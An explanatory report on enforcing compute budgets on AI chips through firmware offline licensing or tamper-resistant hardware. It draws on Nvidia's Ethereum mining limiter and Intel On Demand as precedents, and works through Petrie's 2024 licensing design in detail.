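# Enforcing compute budgets on AI chips by firmware or by tamper-resistant hardware

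## Compute budgets on AI chips, and who might tamper with them

A compute budget is a limit on how much work an AI chip may do before it needs new authorisation. AI chips are specialised processors that developers use by the tens of thousands to train and run large models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Today these chips run for as long as their owners supply power and cooling. A chip with a budget would count its own work and, once it reached the limit, would stop or run very slowly until its owner obtained new authorisation.

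Most proposals for enforcing a compute budget take one of two routes. A manufacturer could write the limit into firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip's own control processors, and send the update to chips already in use. Or it could build chips or chip housings that detect and react to tampering. The firmware route might take about a year and the hardware route several. Which route is worth pursuing depends largely on who is likely to attack the limit and what resources they have.

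### Why a regulator might want one

Governments already use the amount of computation behind a model as a rough measure of its risk. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 United States executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so 100,000 of them working at that rate would pass the European threshold in about 28 hours. Real clusters run below their peak and would take longer.

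*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, argues that compute appeals to regulators because large training runs need power and buildings that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to chips, and operations can be counted. But according to the survey, the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. Under a compute budget, the chip itself would count the operations.

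*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using compute budgets on AI chips for an international pause on the largest training runs. A national regulator or treaty body would grant each operator a quota of FLOP. It might approve renewals automatically in normal times, and refuse them if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, if its owner had links to a banned organisation, or if the risks had grown. The operator can carry the permission to the chip on physical media, so the scheme also works in data centres that keep their machines off the internet. It is usually called offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection.

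In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a more modest use of licences, for chips exported to countries where theft or illegal resale is likely, since a smuggled chip would lose much of its value once its allowance ran out. Licences appeal to treaty parties partly because chips that enforce their own allowance need fewer inspectors on site. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Three included firmware-based offline licensing, and four included kill switches, with which an authority could disable a chip outright.

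Some weaknesses of a budget do not involve tampering. A count of operations does not show what they are used for, and better algorithms keep lowering the number that a given ability requires, so somebody has to keep revising the quotas. A developer could also split a large training run into pieces that each stay under the cap for a single chip. The issuer would have to track the sum of the licences it grants, because 10,000 chips with 10^21 FLOP each together reach the European threshold.

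### Licence, meter and action

O'Gara and colleagues divide any such scheme into three components, following an earlier report from the research organisation RAND. The licence is a small signed file that grants one chip a stated amount of use. The meter records the chip's use. The action is what happens to the chip when the allowance runs out.

The issuer signs each licence with a private key, using an ordinary digital signature. The chip detects counterfeits by checking the signature with the matching public key, which it holds in memory that nobody can rewrite. Each licence also contains its intended chip's identity number, so an operator cannot use it on a second chip, and a serial number that must be higher than the last one the chip accepted, so an operator cannot use it twice. Operators might still hoard valid licences and use them all at once. A clock on the chip would prevent this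 by making licences expire after a set date.

The meter could track almost any measure of activity, such as multiplications, bytes moved to and from memory, energy drawn, or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace the chip's circuits). O'Gara and colleagues report that James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute favours clock cycles because they are easy to count, leave less room for tampering and track the operations used in training fairly well. Modern AI chips already have counters for many of these quantities, but they exist for debugging and the user can reset them. A meter for a compute budget must be beyond the user's control, and it must keep its reading when the power goes off, or the user could restore the allowance by switching the chip off and on again.

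When the allowance runs out, the chip can halt or slow down. The RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, would drop the chip to 1% of its normal performance. Finer control looks possible. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted parts of its memory system one at a time. Cutting the capacity of a shared on-chip memory to an eighth slowed the stage in which a language model reads its input by up to 80%, but barely slowed the stage in which it writes its answer. Making the same memory respond more slowly mainly slowed the writing stage. Ma and Forzani argue against a complete halt because it would also stop harmless work on the same chip and create a single point of failure. Their results come only from a simulation, and they assumed that no attacker could alter the circuits on the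 chip, which is uncertain when the attacker owns it.

No AI chip on sale in December 2026 enforces a compute budget. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), published in May, states that offline licensing does not exist on current hardware, and Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development. The newest control on chips in use is a location check. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require every cloud company outside the United States that rents out its data-centre chips to run software that verifies each chip's identity and location, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The software does not limit how much the chips compute. A bill in Congress, covered in James (2026), *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, would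 let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, but it does not cover chips.

### Quick firmware, slow hardware

If firmware enforces the compute budget, an owner who can replace the firmware can remove the budget. Secure boot prevents this by having the chip check at start-up that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and refuse to run anything else, much as an iPhone refuses apps that Apple has not authorised. But firmware released before the budget existed also carries a genuine signature, so an owner could load that instead. Rollback protection uses a one-way counter to stop the chip from loading older versions, and many phones similarly refuse to go back to an earlier operating system. With attestation, the chip produces a signed statement of its identity and firmware that others can check remotely.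 Google uses such statements to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

Engineers designed these features to protect a machine's users from intruders, but in a licensing scheme the attacker may be the user, who has unsupervised physical access to the chip. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the features on the H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

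Anti-tamper hardware is meant to counter physical attacks on the chip. A tamper-evident device keeps traces of interference that an inspector can find, like the breakable ring on a medicine bottle. A tamper-responsive device reacts to interference by erasing its keys or disabling itself. Either feature can be built into the chip or into a secure enclosure around a chip, a board or a whole rack. Such technology exists, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that most of the research concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. In a cluster of thousands of chips, even rare false alarms would interrupt training.

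Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude from this contrast that firmware could enforce a budget relatively quickly but may fail against highly resourced attackers, while hardware with anti-tamper protection is "more robust but will take longer to develop and deploy". This claim has to be tested against the later evidence. They make it more specific by comparing offline licensing with FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a proposal to seal each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a small supervising processor.

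| | Offline licensing | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to tampering | Low, when firmware enforces it | High |
| Ease of implementation | Easy: firmware updates on existing chips | Difficult: new chip design, or a retrofit |
| Research time needed | Within a year | Several years |
| Main drawback | Circumvention or forged licences if poorly secured | Long research and deployment; not yet deployable |

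Both times in the table are estimates by the schemes' designers, and Al Ramiah and colleagues cite no test for either resistance rating. The two columns are not mutually exclusive, since a FlexHEG could itself check licences, so the table mainly compares where enforcement happens.

Few people dispute the direction of the claim. Petrie, who proposed the firmware scheme, concedes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that sophisticated physical attacks on a single point of failure could defeat it. The timescales are less certain. The firmware estimate of "within a year" holds only for chips that already have the right security features, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that many chips in use do not. For hardware, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that the work would take leading firms 18 months to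 four years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives one to five years for chips that destroy their own capabilities when someone tampers with them. Ansari adds four years for protected chips to spread widely enough, which turns the CNAS estimate into five and a half to eight years. Meanwhile, the stock of chips without the new protection keeps growing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and chips sold before a new protection exists can receive it only by firmware update or retrofit. CNAS therefore treats the two routes as stages, starting with firmware licences for exports to risky destinations, followed by tamper-evident devices and then stronger protection in later generations of chips.

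### Three kinds of attacker

"Low" and "high" tamper resistance mean little without a specified attacker. Ansari sorts attackers by capability. Commercial actors, who want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties, mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, and properly enforced secure boot can in principle stop them. Well-resourced non-state actors, working from countries that tolerate them, can also attack the hardware physically with commercially available equipment, but only on selected chips. Nation-states have laboratories that can take a chip apart and reverse-engineer it completely.

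Even a state would gain little by removing the budget from one chip, because a single H100 running at 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Frontier developers use 100,000 chips or more, so the important figure is the cost of attacking a whole fleet. This is roughly F + n × c, where F is the cost of developing the attack, c is the cost of applying it to one chip and n is the number of chips. If opening and altering a chip costs $20,000, including the chips ruined along the way, then altering 100,000 chips costs $2 billion. A firmware flaw might cost $5 million to find and almost nothing to reuse. These dollar figures are invented, but the difference between the two cost patterns is real. An attack that costs little to repeat is called scalable, and it can defeat the budget on every chip at once. The extreme case is theft of the licence issuer's private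 key, which would let the thief sign valid licences for every chip in the scheme.

Ansari therefore thinks it implausible that even a state would alter thousands of chips one by one. Ansari worries more about supply-chain compromise, in which a state plants a weakness during design, manufacture or packaging, and every chip in the production run inherits it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting the damage from any scalable attack by varying chip designs, so that one flaw does not affect every chip, and through the normal replacement of chips every two or three years.

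Attackers also differ in how much they fear discovery. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and are very averse to being discovered. In covertly adversarial settings, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In openly adversarial settings, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered. Cryptographers have a similar concept, the covert adversary, who tries to cheat but does not want to be caught. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission against Rational Adversaries* (2020) credits it to Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Such an attacker holds back when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating.

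A covert attacker who has to open chips one at a time is more likely to be caught the more chips they alter. Suppose inspectors pick 1% of a fleet at random, and tampering always leaves a mark they can find. An attacker who has altered ten chips escapes notice about 90% of the time, but for one who has altered 500, the chance that every altered chip misses the sample is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Tamper-evident hardware can thus deter a state that wants to remain in good standing under a treaty. Ansari's standard for nation-states is that an attack should leave evidence, an approach borrowed from the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Meeting this standard requires inspectors with access, and seals good enough that a broken one isn't mistaken for a worn one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence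 Research Institute, does not rely on seals alone and makes guards, access controls and inspection a precondition.

None of this helps against an overt attacker. A government that has left the treaty, or a group that has seized a data centre, does not care if a broken seal reveals its tampering. Only a chip that stops working under attack, or one that costs more to unlock than its computing is worth, would hold such an attacker back.

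## Limits on chips already sold: Nvidia's mining limiter and Intel On Demand

Nvidia and Intel have already sold processors that restrict what their owners can do with them. In 2021 Nvidia began halving the speed at which some of its graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2023 Intel launched server processors with certain features disabled until the buyer paid for a licence. Both restrictions applied to chips on the customer's own premises, where a compute budget would also have to work, though neither was itself a compute budget.

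### How Nvidia slowed the miners

At that time, Ethereum paid people called miners to perform a repetitive calculation that graphics cards did well. A card's hash rate is the number of these calculations it completes each second. In early 2021, a miner could earn about $15 a day with one RTX 3090, then Nvidia's top gaming card (Smith and Cutress, 2021, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*). Miners bought cards in bulk, and gamers found stores sold out. Nvidia also had reason to worry, because miners had sold off their used cards after the previous boom and hurt its sales.

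On 18 February 2021 Nvidia announced that it would limit how fast its next card, the RTX 3060, could mine Ethereum. The card's drivers, the software through which a computer's operating system controls it, would detect specific features of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the hash rate, or mining speed, "by around 50 percent" (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). The card went on sale on 25 February. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards that could not drive a display.

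Users can replace drivers, so a limit that existed only in a driver would be weak. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes Nvidia describing its protection as a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's firmware). Nvidia published little else about the design, but the driver seems to have detected mining and slowed it. The firmware and silicon seem to have blocked any driver without Nvidia's signature, on the same principle as secure boot.

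Nvidia did not limit the cards it had already sold. Smith and Cutress explained that it had little choice, because those cards accepted older drivers that contained no limit, and miners could keep using them. They also saw a risk for the new card, the RTX 3060. If miners defeated the limit in just one driver, every RTX 3060 could use that driver.

### The driver that Nvidia released by mistake

In the second week of March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060's launch, Nvidia itself released a driver without the complete limit, version 470.05, to developers and Windows testers. Notebookcheck reported that the card's hash rate rose from 25 million calculations a second to between 45 and 50 million with this driver, which users did not have to modify. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and took it down.

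The signature check worked as designed. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver was a genuine Nvidia product with a genuine signature, so the cards accepted it. The failure was in Nvidia's procedure for deciding which code to sign and release. Taking the driver down did not help much, because people had copies and the driver had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the release was for Windows, whereas industrial miners mostly use Linux, and because a further check on how the card was connected to the computer still worked.

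A compute budget delivered by firmware would have the same weak point. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, warns that chips can keep running a single flawed release indefinitely if their owners do not install a later one. An owner who benefits from the flaw would not want to install the fix. The manufacturer could give each release an expiry date, but then the chip would need a clock that its owner cannot set back, and honest owners who updated late would temporarily lose the use of their machines.

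Nvidia fixed the limiter in new cards. From mid-May 2021 it shipped a revised RTX 3060, and on 18 May it announced versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti with the limit, labelled "Lite Hash Rate". According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, the firmware on these three required a minimum driver version, which blocked older drivers that lacked the limit. This was a simple form of rollback protection. The change again applied only to newly manufactured cards, as Nvidia stressed in Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. By then the RTX 3080 had been on sale without a limit for eight months, and Nvidia never limited the RTX 3090.

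Nvidia switched new production to limited cards quickly. It reported that they made up more than 80% of its shipments of that generation of gaming cards in the quarter from May to July 2021, about five months after the first one went on sale, in a statement reproduced in GfxSpeak's *Nvidia's Q2 FY22 results* (2021). Nvidia has not said how long it had worked on the limiter before that first sale. The figure does not show that most cards reached gamers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Posts All-Time High Quarterly Revenue* concluded, because a miner could buy a limited card and wait for someone to unlock it.

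### Seventy per cent, then all of it

On 15 August 2021, less than three months after the Lite Hash Rate cards began to ship, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a popular mining program had raised them from 50% of their full mining rate to between 68% and 70%. TechRadar's *Cryptominers keep hacking away at Nvidia's mining limiter, now get 70% efficiency* (2021) described the program as a workaround that applied only to the Ethereum algorithm and did not remove the limit. This suggests that the weakness was in the part of the system that recognised mining and decided how much to slow it. Miners could have exploited that weakness even if the signature checks worked perfectly.

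On 23 February 2022, Nvidia learned of an intrusion into its network, and it later confirmed that the attacker had taken employee credentials and proprietary information. IT Pro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands* (2022) reports that a group calling itself LAPSU$ said it had the limiter's source code and offered to sell a program that would bypass the limiter. Nvidia's statement did not mention the limiter.

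About ten weeks later, on 8 May 2022, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reported that the mining company NiceHash had restored the full hash rate on every limited card except two recent models, and that an outside tester had confirmed it. A competitor, Kryptex, announced a similar unlock soon afterwards, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. The two remaining models had a third version of the limiter, which Nvidia had introduced that year. Before the end of May, miners could run those models at 90% of their full hash rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

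NiceHash did not explain how its software worked, so the public does not know which layer failed in May 2022. No public evidence connects the unlock to the stolen source code, though the timing is suspicious. Miners had already recovered part of the lost speed six months before the theft. The theft matters for a compute budget either way, because a chip company that enforces a limit has to store design files and signing keys, which can be stolen.

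Nvidia itself removed the limit after Ethereum stopped rewarding miners on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that does not need their calculations. By 13 October, owners had noticed that the latest driver no longer contained the limit, though the release notes did not mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the removal on an RTX 3080 Ti. With the new driver, the card's rate on a closely related currency rose from 75 million to over 103 million calculations a second.

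So changing the driver was enough to remove the limit from existing cards in October 2022, as it had been in March 2021. The handshake with the silicon helped control which drivers could run, but the driver enforced the limit. The limit therefore lasted only as long as every driver that passed the check enforced it.

The limiter was fully unlocked a little over 14 months after the first sale. It may still have served Nvidia's purpose for part of that time, since a card that mines at 50% or 70% of its full speed is worth less to a miner than one that mines at 100%. Nvidia only needed to shift demand during a shortage that would end on its own, and it could drop the limiter once mining was no longer profitable. But a regulator trying to prevent one dangerous training run would fail if the run took place after the unlock, even if the limiter had worked until then.

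### Recognising a workload and counting total use

Nvidia's mining limiter required the driver to identify what a program was doing. A compute budget works without this information, because a counter of clock cycles advances in the same way whether the chip is drawing a game, mining or training a language model. Petrie therefore expects a firmware budget to be "probably simpler" to build than the mining limiter.

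Billy Tallis, in a comment under the article by Smith and Cutress, compared Nvidia's limiter with Intel's long-standing block on running its cheaper processors above their rated speed. Intel's rule is easy to enforce because the chip can measure its own speed. Identifying the purpose of a piece of software is "an entirely different kind of problem". Tallis thought Nvidia could build a secure lock, but that the hard part was detecting when to apply it, a task Tallis compared to writing an antivirus program.

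People can adjust a forbidden program until a narrow detector misses it or slows it less. Broadening the detector to prevent this tends to slow more customers who have done nothing wrong. Nvidia's limiter also slowed mining of some currencies that resembled Ethereum, such as Ethereum Classic, but left others at full speed. Some miners mined one of the unaffected currencies alongside Ethereum to use the capacity that the limiter had freed.

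Ethereum mining was also unusually easy to target. It consisted almost entirely of random reads from memory, a pattern that Smith called rather easy to tell apart from games and other computing. Smith had never seen the limiter slow anything else. Miners could not disguise the calculation by changing it, because the whole Ethereum network had to agree on the answer. A company that trains AI models can change the model's structure, the batch size or the precision of the arithmetic and still get a useful model. Training also relies on the same matrix multiplications as ordinary use of a finished model. Miners with a fixed algorithm got from 50% to 70% in three months, so a limiter that tried to recognise forbidden training would probably do worse.

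Counting is simple, but a budget stops a hospital's research as readily as an illegal training run. Every owner of a covered chip therefore needs licences, including the great majority whom the regulator has no reason to suspect, whereas gamers had to do nothing under Nvidia's limiter. Counting also solves only the problem of recognising what a chip is running. If Nvidia had signed and released firmware that failed to check the counter, the result would have been the same as in March 2021.

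Nvidia has since returned to such restrictions to sell gaming cards in China under American export rules. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* quotes a forum user who said that one such card locks itself after three seconds of certain kinds of work, but Nvidia has not confirmed this. Nvidia fixed the AI speed of a later version in firmware, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough, says China*, but China banned that card. A fixed speed limit does not require the card to detect particular kinds of work, but it does not limit total computation, since the owner can run the card for longer or buy more cards.

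### Features for sale inside an Intel processor

Nvidia's cards ran at full speed unless the driver recognised mining, whereas a feature sold through Intel On Demand stays off until the processor accepts a licence for it. A compute budget would also block use until the chip received authorisation, so Intel's scheme, though much less well known, is the closer technical precedent.

The features are accelerators, small circuits inside Intel's Xeon server processors that speed up jobs such as compression, encryption and database searches. Intel argued that customers often do not know when they buy a processor whether their software will use the accelerators. With On Demand, customers could buy the processor with the accelerators disabled and pay later to enable them. When Intel launched its fourth generation of Xeon processors in January 2023, 36 of the 52 models supported the scheme, according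 to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023). Intel had annoyed customers in 2010 with a similar scheme that charged $50 to unlock features of a cheap desktop processor.

Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand*, a manual for server administrators, describes how to license a processor feature. The administrator orders the feature, receives a code by e-mail, and enters it on Lenovo's website with the processor's unique identity number. The site then generates an activation key for that one processor. The administrator installs the key through the server's management software and switches the power off and on to activate the feature. Anyone with several keys must install them in the order they were bought. If the processor breaks, the site can issue a new key for its replacement.

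According to the Linux kernel documentation, the processor first stores a key certificate in internal memory that keeps its contents without power. It uses the certificate to check that an activation file is genuine before turning anything on. It can also produce a state certificate that lists its current configuration. Much of this matches the offline licensing proposals, and none of the installation steps requires the processor to contact Intel.

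Customers could pay once for permanent activation or, as TechSpot describes, choose a "metered adoption model" and pay according to use. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reports that Linux 6.2 added support for reading the meter's certificates. Intel therefore had the three components of a compute budget (a licence, a meter and an action) in a product that it sold to ordinary companies, but it used them for billing. The action affected an optional accelerator, and the rest of the processor worked whether or not the customer paid. According to Lenovo's manual, sending in the state report was also optional, whereas a regulator would have to require it.

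Intel had to plan the scheme before it made the chips. The accelerators, identity number, protected memory and checking logic were in the silicon from the factory, and Lenovo's manual says that the scheme works only on processors built for it. No update could add it to an older Xeon. The scheme also took a long time to develop. Intel's first public code dates from 24 September 2021, when *Documentation* (Box, 2021) described "a post manufacturing mechanism for activating additional silicon features". The commercial launch came more than 15 months later, and Intel had already tried the business model with some customers on the two previous generations.

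Seven companies joined as providers, including HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Officially Introduces Pay-As-You-Go Chip Licensing*. These firms build servers or rent them out, so the list doesn't show how many customers bought a licence, and Intel has not published a number. Buyers disliked paying a second time for circuits they already owned, and Intel's main competitor, AMD, charged no such fees. Large cloud companies had little reason to pay extra at their scale, and the scheme "never gained mass traction", according to TechPowerUp's *Intel Kills Pay-to-Use "Software Defined Silicon" Initiative*.

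Intel appears to have abandoned On Demand. It archived the public code on 10 November 2025 and removed most of the related pages from its website. Intel has made no announcement, so Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* infers the end of the programme from these signs. Killian notes in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* that the current Xeon 6 processors do not include it. He hopes somebody will find a way to unlock the older processors once Intel stops selling keys, because their disabled features would otherwise stay disabled for good. Under a compute budget, the licence issuer closing down or losing its funding would be far more serious, because whole chips would stop. A treaty would therefore have to say who takes over the signing keys.

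### Who had a reason to cheat

Killian's hope also suggests that no unlock for On Demand was in circulation. This is weak evidence that the lock was secure, because few people wanted to break it. A company that unlocked an accelerator without paying would save a fee on a feature that its software might not even use, and it would risk a quarrel with its supplier. It could also buy a fully enabled processor instead, or one from AMD.

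Miners could estimate how much they would gain by bypassing the limiter. An RTX 3060 without the limit earned about $5 a day in profit in March 2021, by Smith's estimate. If the limiter halved that profit, a miner with 1,000 cards would lose $2,500 a day, or more than $900,000 over a year at the same prices. Most miners downloaded a program from one of several developers instead of finding the weakness themselves. The attack was scalable because using the program on each additional card cost almost nothing.

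An AI company that had used up its compute budget would resemble the miners more than Intel's customers in its incentive to bypass the limit. In one respect its incentive would be stronger, because the limiter left a miner half the hash rate, whereas a chip that halts earns its owner nothing. But large AI developers have known addresses, auditors and a continuing need to buy chips from the same manufacturer. Miners were numerous and often anonymous, and Nvidia had no practical way to punish them. A legal penalty, or a refusal to sell the next generation of chips, might deter a company that could easily obtain an unlocking program. Either would be much less likely to deter a smuggler, who is already breaking the law.

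O'Gara and colleagues want hardware controls that can withstand attackers "up to and including state-level actors". Neither case involved such an attacker, since states had no reason to care about Ethereum mining on gaming cards or about database accelerators. Nothing in the published record suggests that miners opened a chip or tampered with its circuits, because software was enough and cost less. Nvidia's limiter therefore shows how little an attacker may need when the reward is good and the limit depends on a driver. Neither case shows how well a firmware budget on a data-centre chip would withstand people who can take the chip apart.

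## A compute budget delivered by firmware update: the offline licensing design of 2024

In January 2024, a year after Intel launched On Demand, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND proposed licences for a whole AI chip instead of an optional accelerator. Their report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, called the scheme offline licensing. Ansari notes that RAND compared it with On Demand, which was still on sale.

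The idea grew out of American export controls. The Department of Commerce, which decides where companies may sell advanced AI chips, had shown interest in on-chip controls in October 2023, when it asked for comments on its rules. The subtitle of RAND's paper refers to exempting chips from those rules. If a chip could limit its own use, its manufacturer might be allowed to sell it in places that were otherwise off limits. In the same month as RAND's paper, CNAS described a similar arrangement called "operating licenses", in which a dedicated security module on the chip would need a regularly renewed key.

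Both reports were overviews and left most of the engineering open. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, April 2024) describes the simplest version that might run on existing chips. Petrie wanted a scheme that approved owners would hardly notice and others would find as hard as possible to evade. It also had to be deployable within a year, preferably as an update to chips already sold, and easy to replace with something better. Petrie calls the design a "somewhat opinionated best guess", and it does not depend on any particular chip.

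### From start-up to halt

Petrie's sample licence contains an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles, the identity number of the one chip that may use it, and the licence's own number. The regulator signs the licence, and the firmware contains the public key for checking the signature. An owner cannot substitute a different key, because any change to the firmware would invalidate the manufacturer's signature.

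The chip then works as follows.

1. At start-up, secure boot checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence and makes four checks. The chip number must match, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (a negative number would fail), and the regulator's signature must be genuine.
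3. If no licence passes, the chip displays an error message asking for one and does no computing.
4. If a licence passes, the firmware records its number as used and then adds its cycles to the chip's allowance.
5. The chip works normally while the allowance counts down with each clock cycle.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The chip can store several licences and move from one to the next. This matters in training, where thousands of chips work in sync and one halted chip can delay the others.

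Any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power, so an owner who loads a week's licence and restarts the chip after a day loses the other six days. Petrie accepts this loss because preserving the allowance would require the chip to store a running total in permanent memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a future chip could save the count to permanent memory every hour or so and use a small capacitor, which a firmware update cannot add, to power one last save when the electricity fails.

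Petrie's chip stops completely, whereas RAND's slows to 1% of full speed. The difference is small for a large training run, because a run that takes a month at full speed would take more than eight years at 1%.

### What a licence for 10^15 cycles allows

Petrie gives four reasons for counting clock cycles. Cycles are the closest measure of how long somebody has used a chip, and a regulator can easily write rules about time. All AI chips can count them. A chip probably has several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering with one. Finally, the design is meant to turn chips on or off, which does not require a finer measure.

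Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Petrie's paper in support of firmware that counts FLOP, but Petrie's design counts cycles. To convert cycles into FLOP, a regulator would have to make assumptions about the chip and its use.

The sample licence of 10^15 cycles lasts about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days, on a chip that runs at 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles a second). If the chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, which is 40% of the H100's rough peak, the licence covers about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

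A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 of these chips would require 10^21 FLOP from each chip, which takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Each chip would use a little more than four licences, so the developer would have to load five. A regulator that became alarmed in the second week could refuse further licences, and the run would stop at less than half its planned size unless the developer had licences in reserve.

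A smaller training run could finish before any chip needed a second licence. One licence for each of the 100,000 chips covers 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which the developer would pass in about three days. With 425,000 chips, one licence each would cover the full 10^26 FLOP.

The conversion also depends on the software. A cycle counts the same whether the chip is multiplying matrices or waiting for data. A developer who raised the useful rate from 4 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^14 operations a second would get 50% more training from the same licence. Newer chips do more work per cycle, so the regulator would have to set a different allowance for each model of chip.

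A more basic limitation of cycle counting is that each chip records only its own total. That total does not show whether the chip is one of 100,000 training a single model or is answering a customer's questions by itself. The regulator can add up the licences it has granted to each owner, but the sum does not distinguish the two cases either. A company with 100,000 busy chips needs about 425,000 licences every 29 days, whatever the chips are doing. If the regulator grants them for ordinary commercial service, the company can use them to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

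In practice, the regulator can approve or reject a chip's owner but cannot cap a particular training run. This suits export controls, which usually concern who has the chips. An international limit on the size of training runs needs more, such as a record of the computation as it moves from chip to chip, which is one of FlexHEG's aims.

Petrie expects that a later firmware update could add finer controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a rule that blocks training spread over more than 16 chips. Such a rule would bring back the problem of recognising what a chip is doing, which Nvidia's mining limiter never fully solved. The same report considers stricter licensing, in which a verifier approves each job before the chips will run it. It estimates two to five years for this version and warns that the verifier might need substantial access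 to the developer's algorithms.

### How many licences a chip can remember

A chip must keep a record of the licences it has used, or its owner could reuse them. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for this record because someone with access to the board can often rewrite it. Encrypting and signing the record does not fully solve the problem, since an owner could restore an earlier, genuine copy.

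Petrie's preferred answer is eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow but never restore. Chips with rollback protection already use such one-way memory to store the minimum firmware version. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits, but says the public documents for Nvidia's H100 do not give the number.

Each bit can change only once, from unblown to blown, and the chip must change at least one bit to record each new licence. The chip can therefore accept at most as many licences as it has spare bits, even if it still works after they run out. Monthly renewal for five years needs 60 bits, and weekly renewal needs 260. With only 30 spare bits, each licence would have to last two months to cover the same five years.

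The shortage is worse because the chip loses its remaining allowance whenever the power is cut, so every restart requires a new licence and uses another bit. An owner with monthly licences who restarted the chip once a week, for maintenance or because of faults, would use about 260 bits in five years instead of 60. Petrie suggests larger licences to make the bits last longer, but owners would then lose more at each restart.

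Larger licences also make it harder for the regulator to stop a run. On the figures above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days. A developer who had just loaded monthly licences could finish the run on them, even if the regulator decided on the first day to issue no more. With weekly licences, the run would stop within seven days of that decision, provided the owner had no others stored. The choice between monthly and weekly licences may depend on about 200 bits of memory that only the manufacturer knows about.

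For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie proposes that the chip instead produce a request containing a new random number at each start-up. The owner would send the request to the regulator, which would sign it and send it back. An old reply would not work because it would contain the wrong number, so the chip would not need to keep a record of past licences. This should also prevent owners from storing up permissions in advance.

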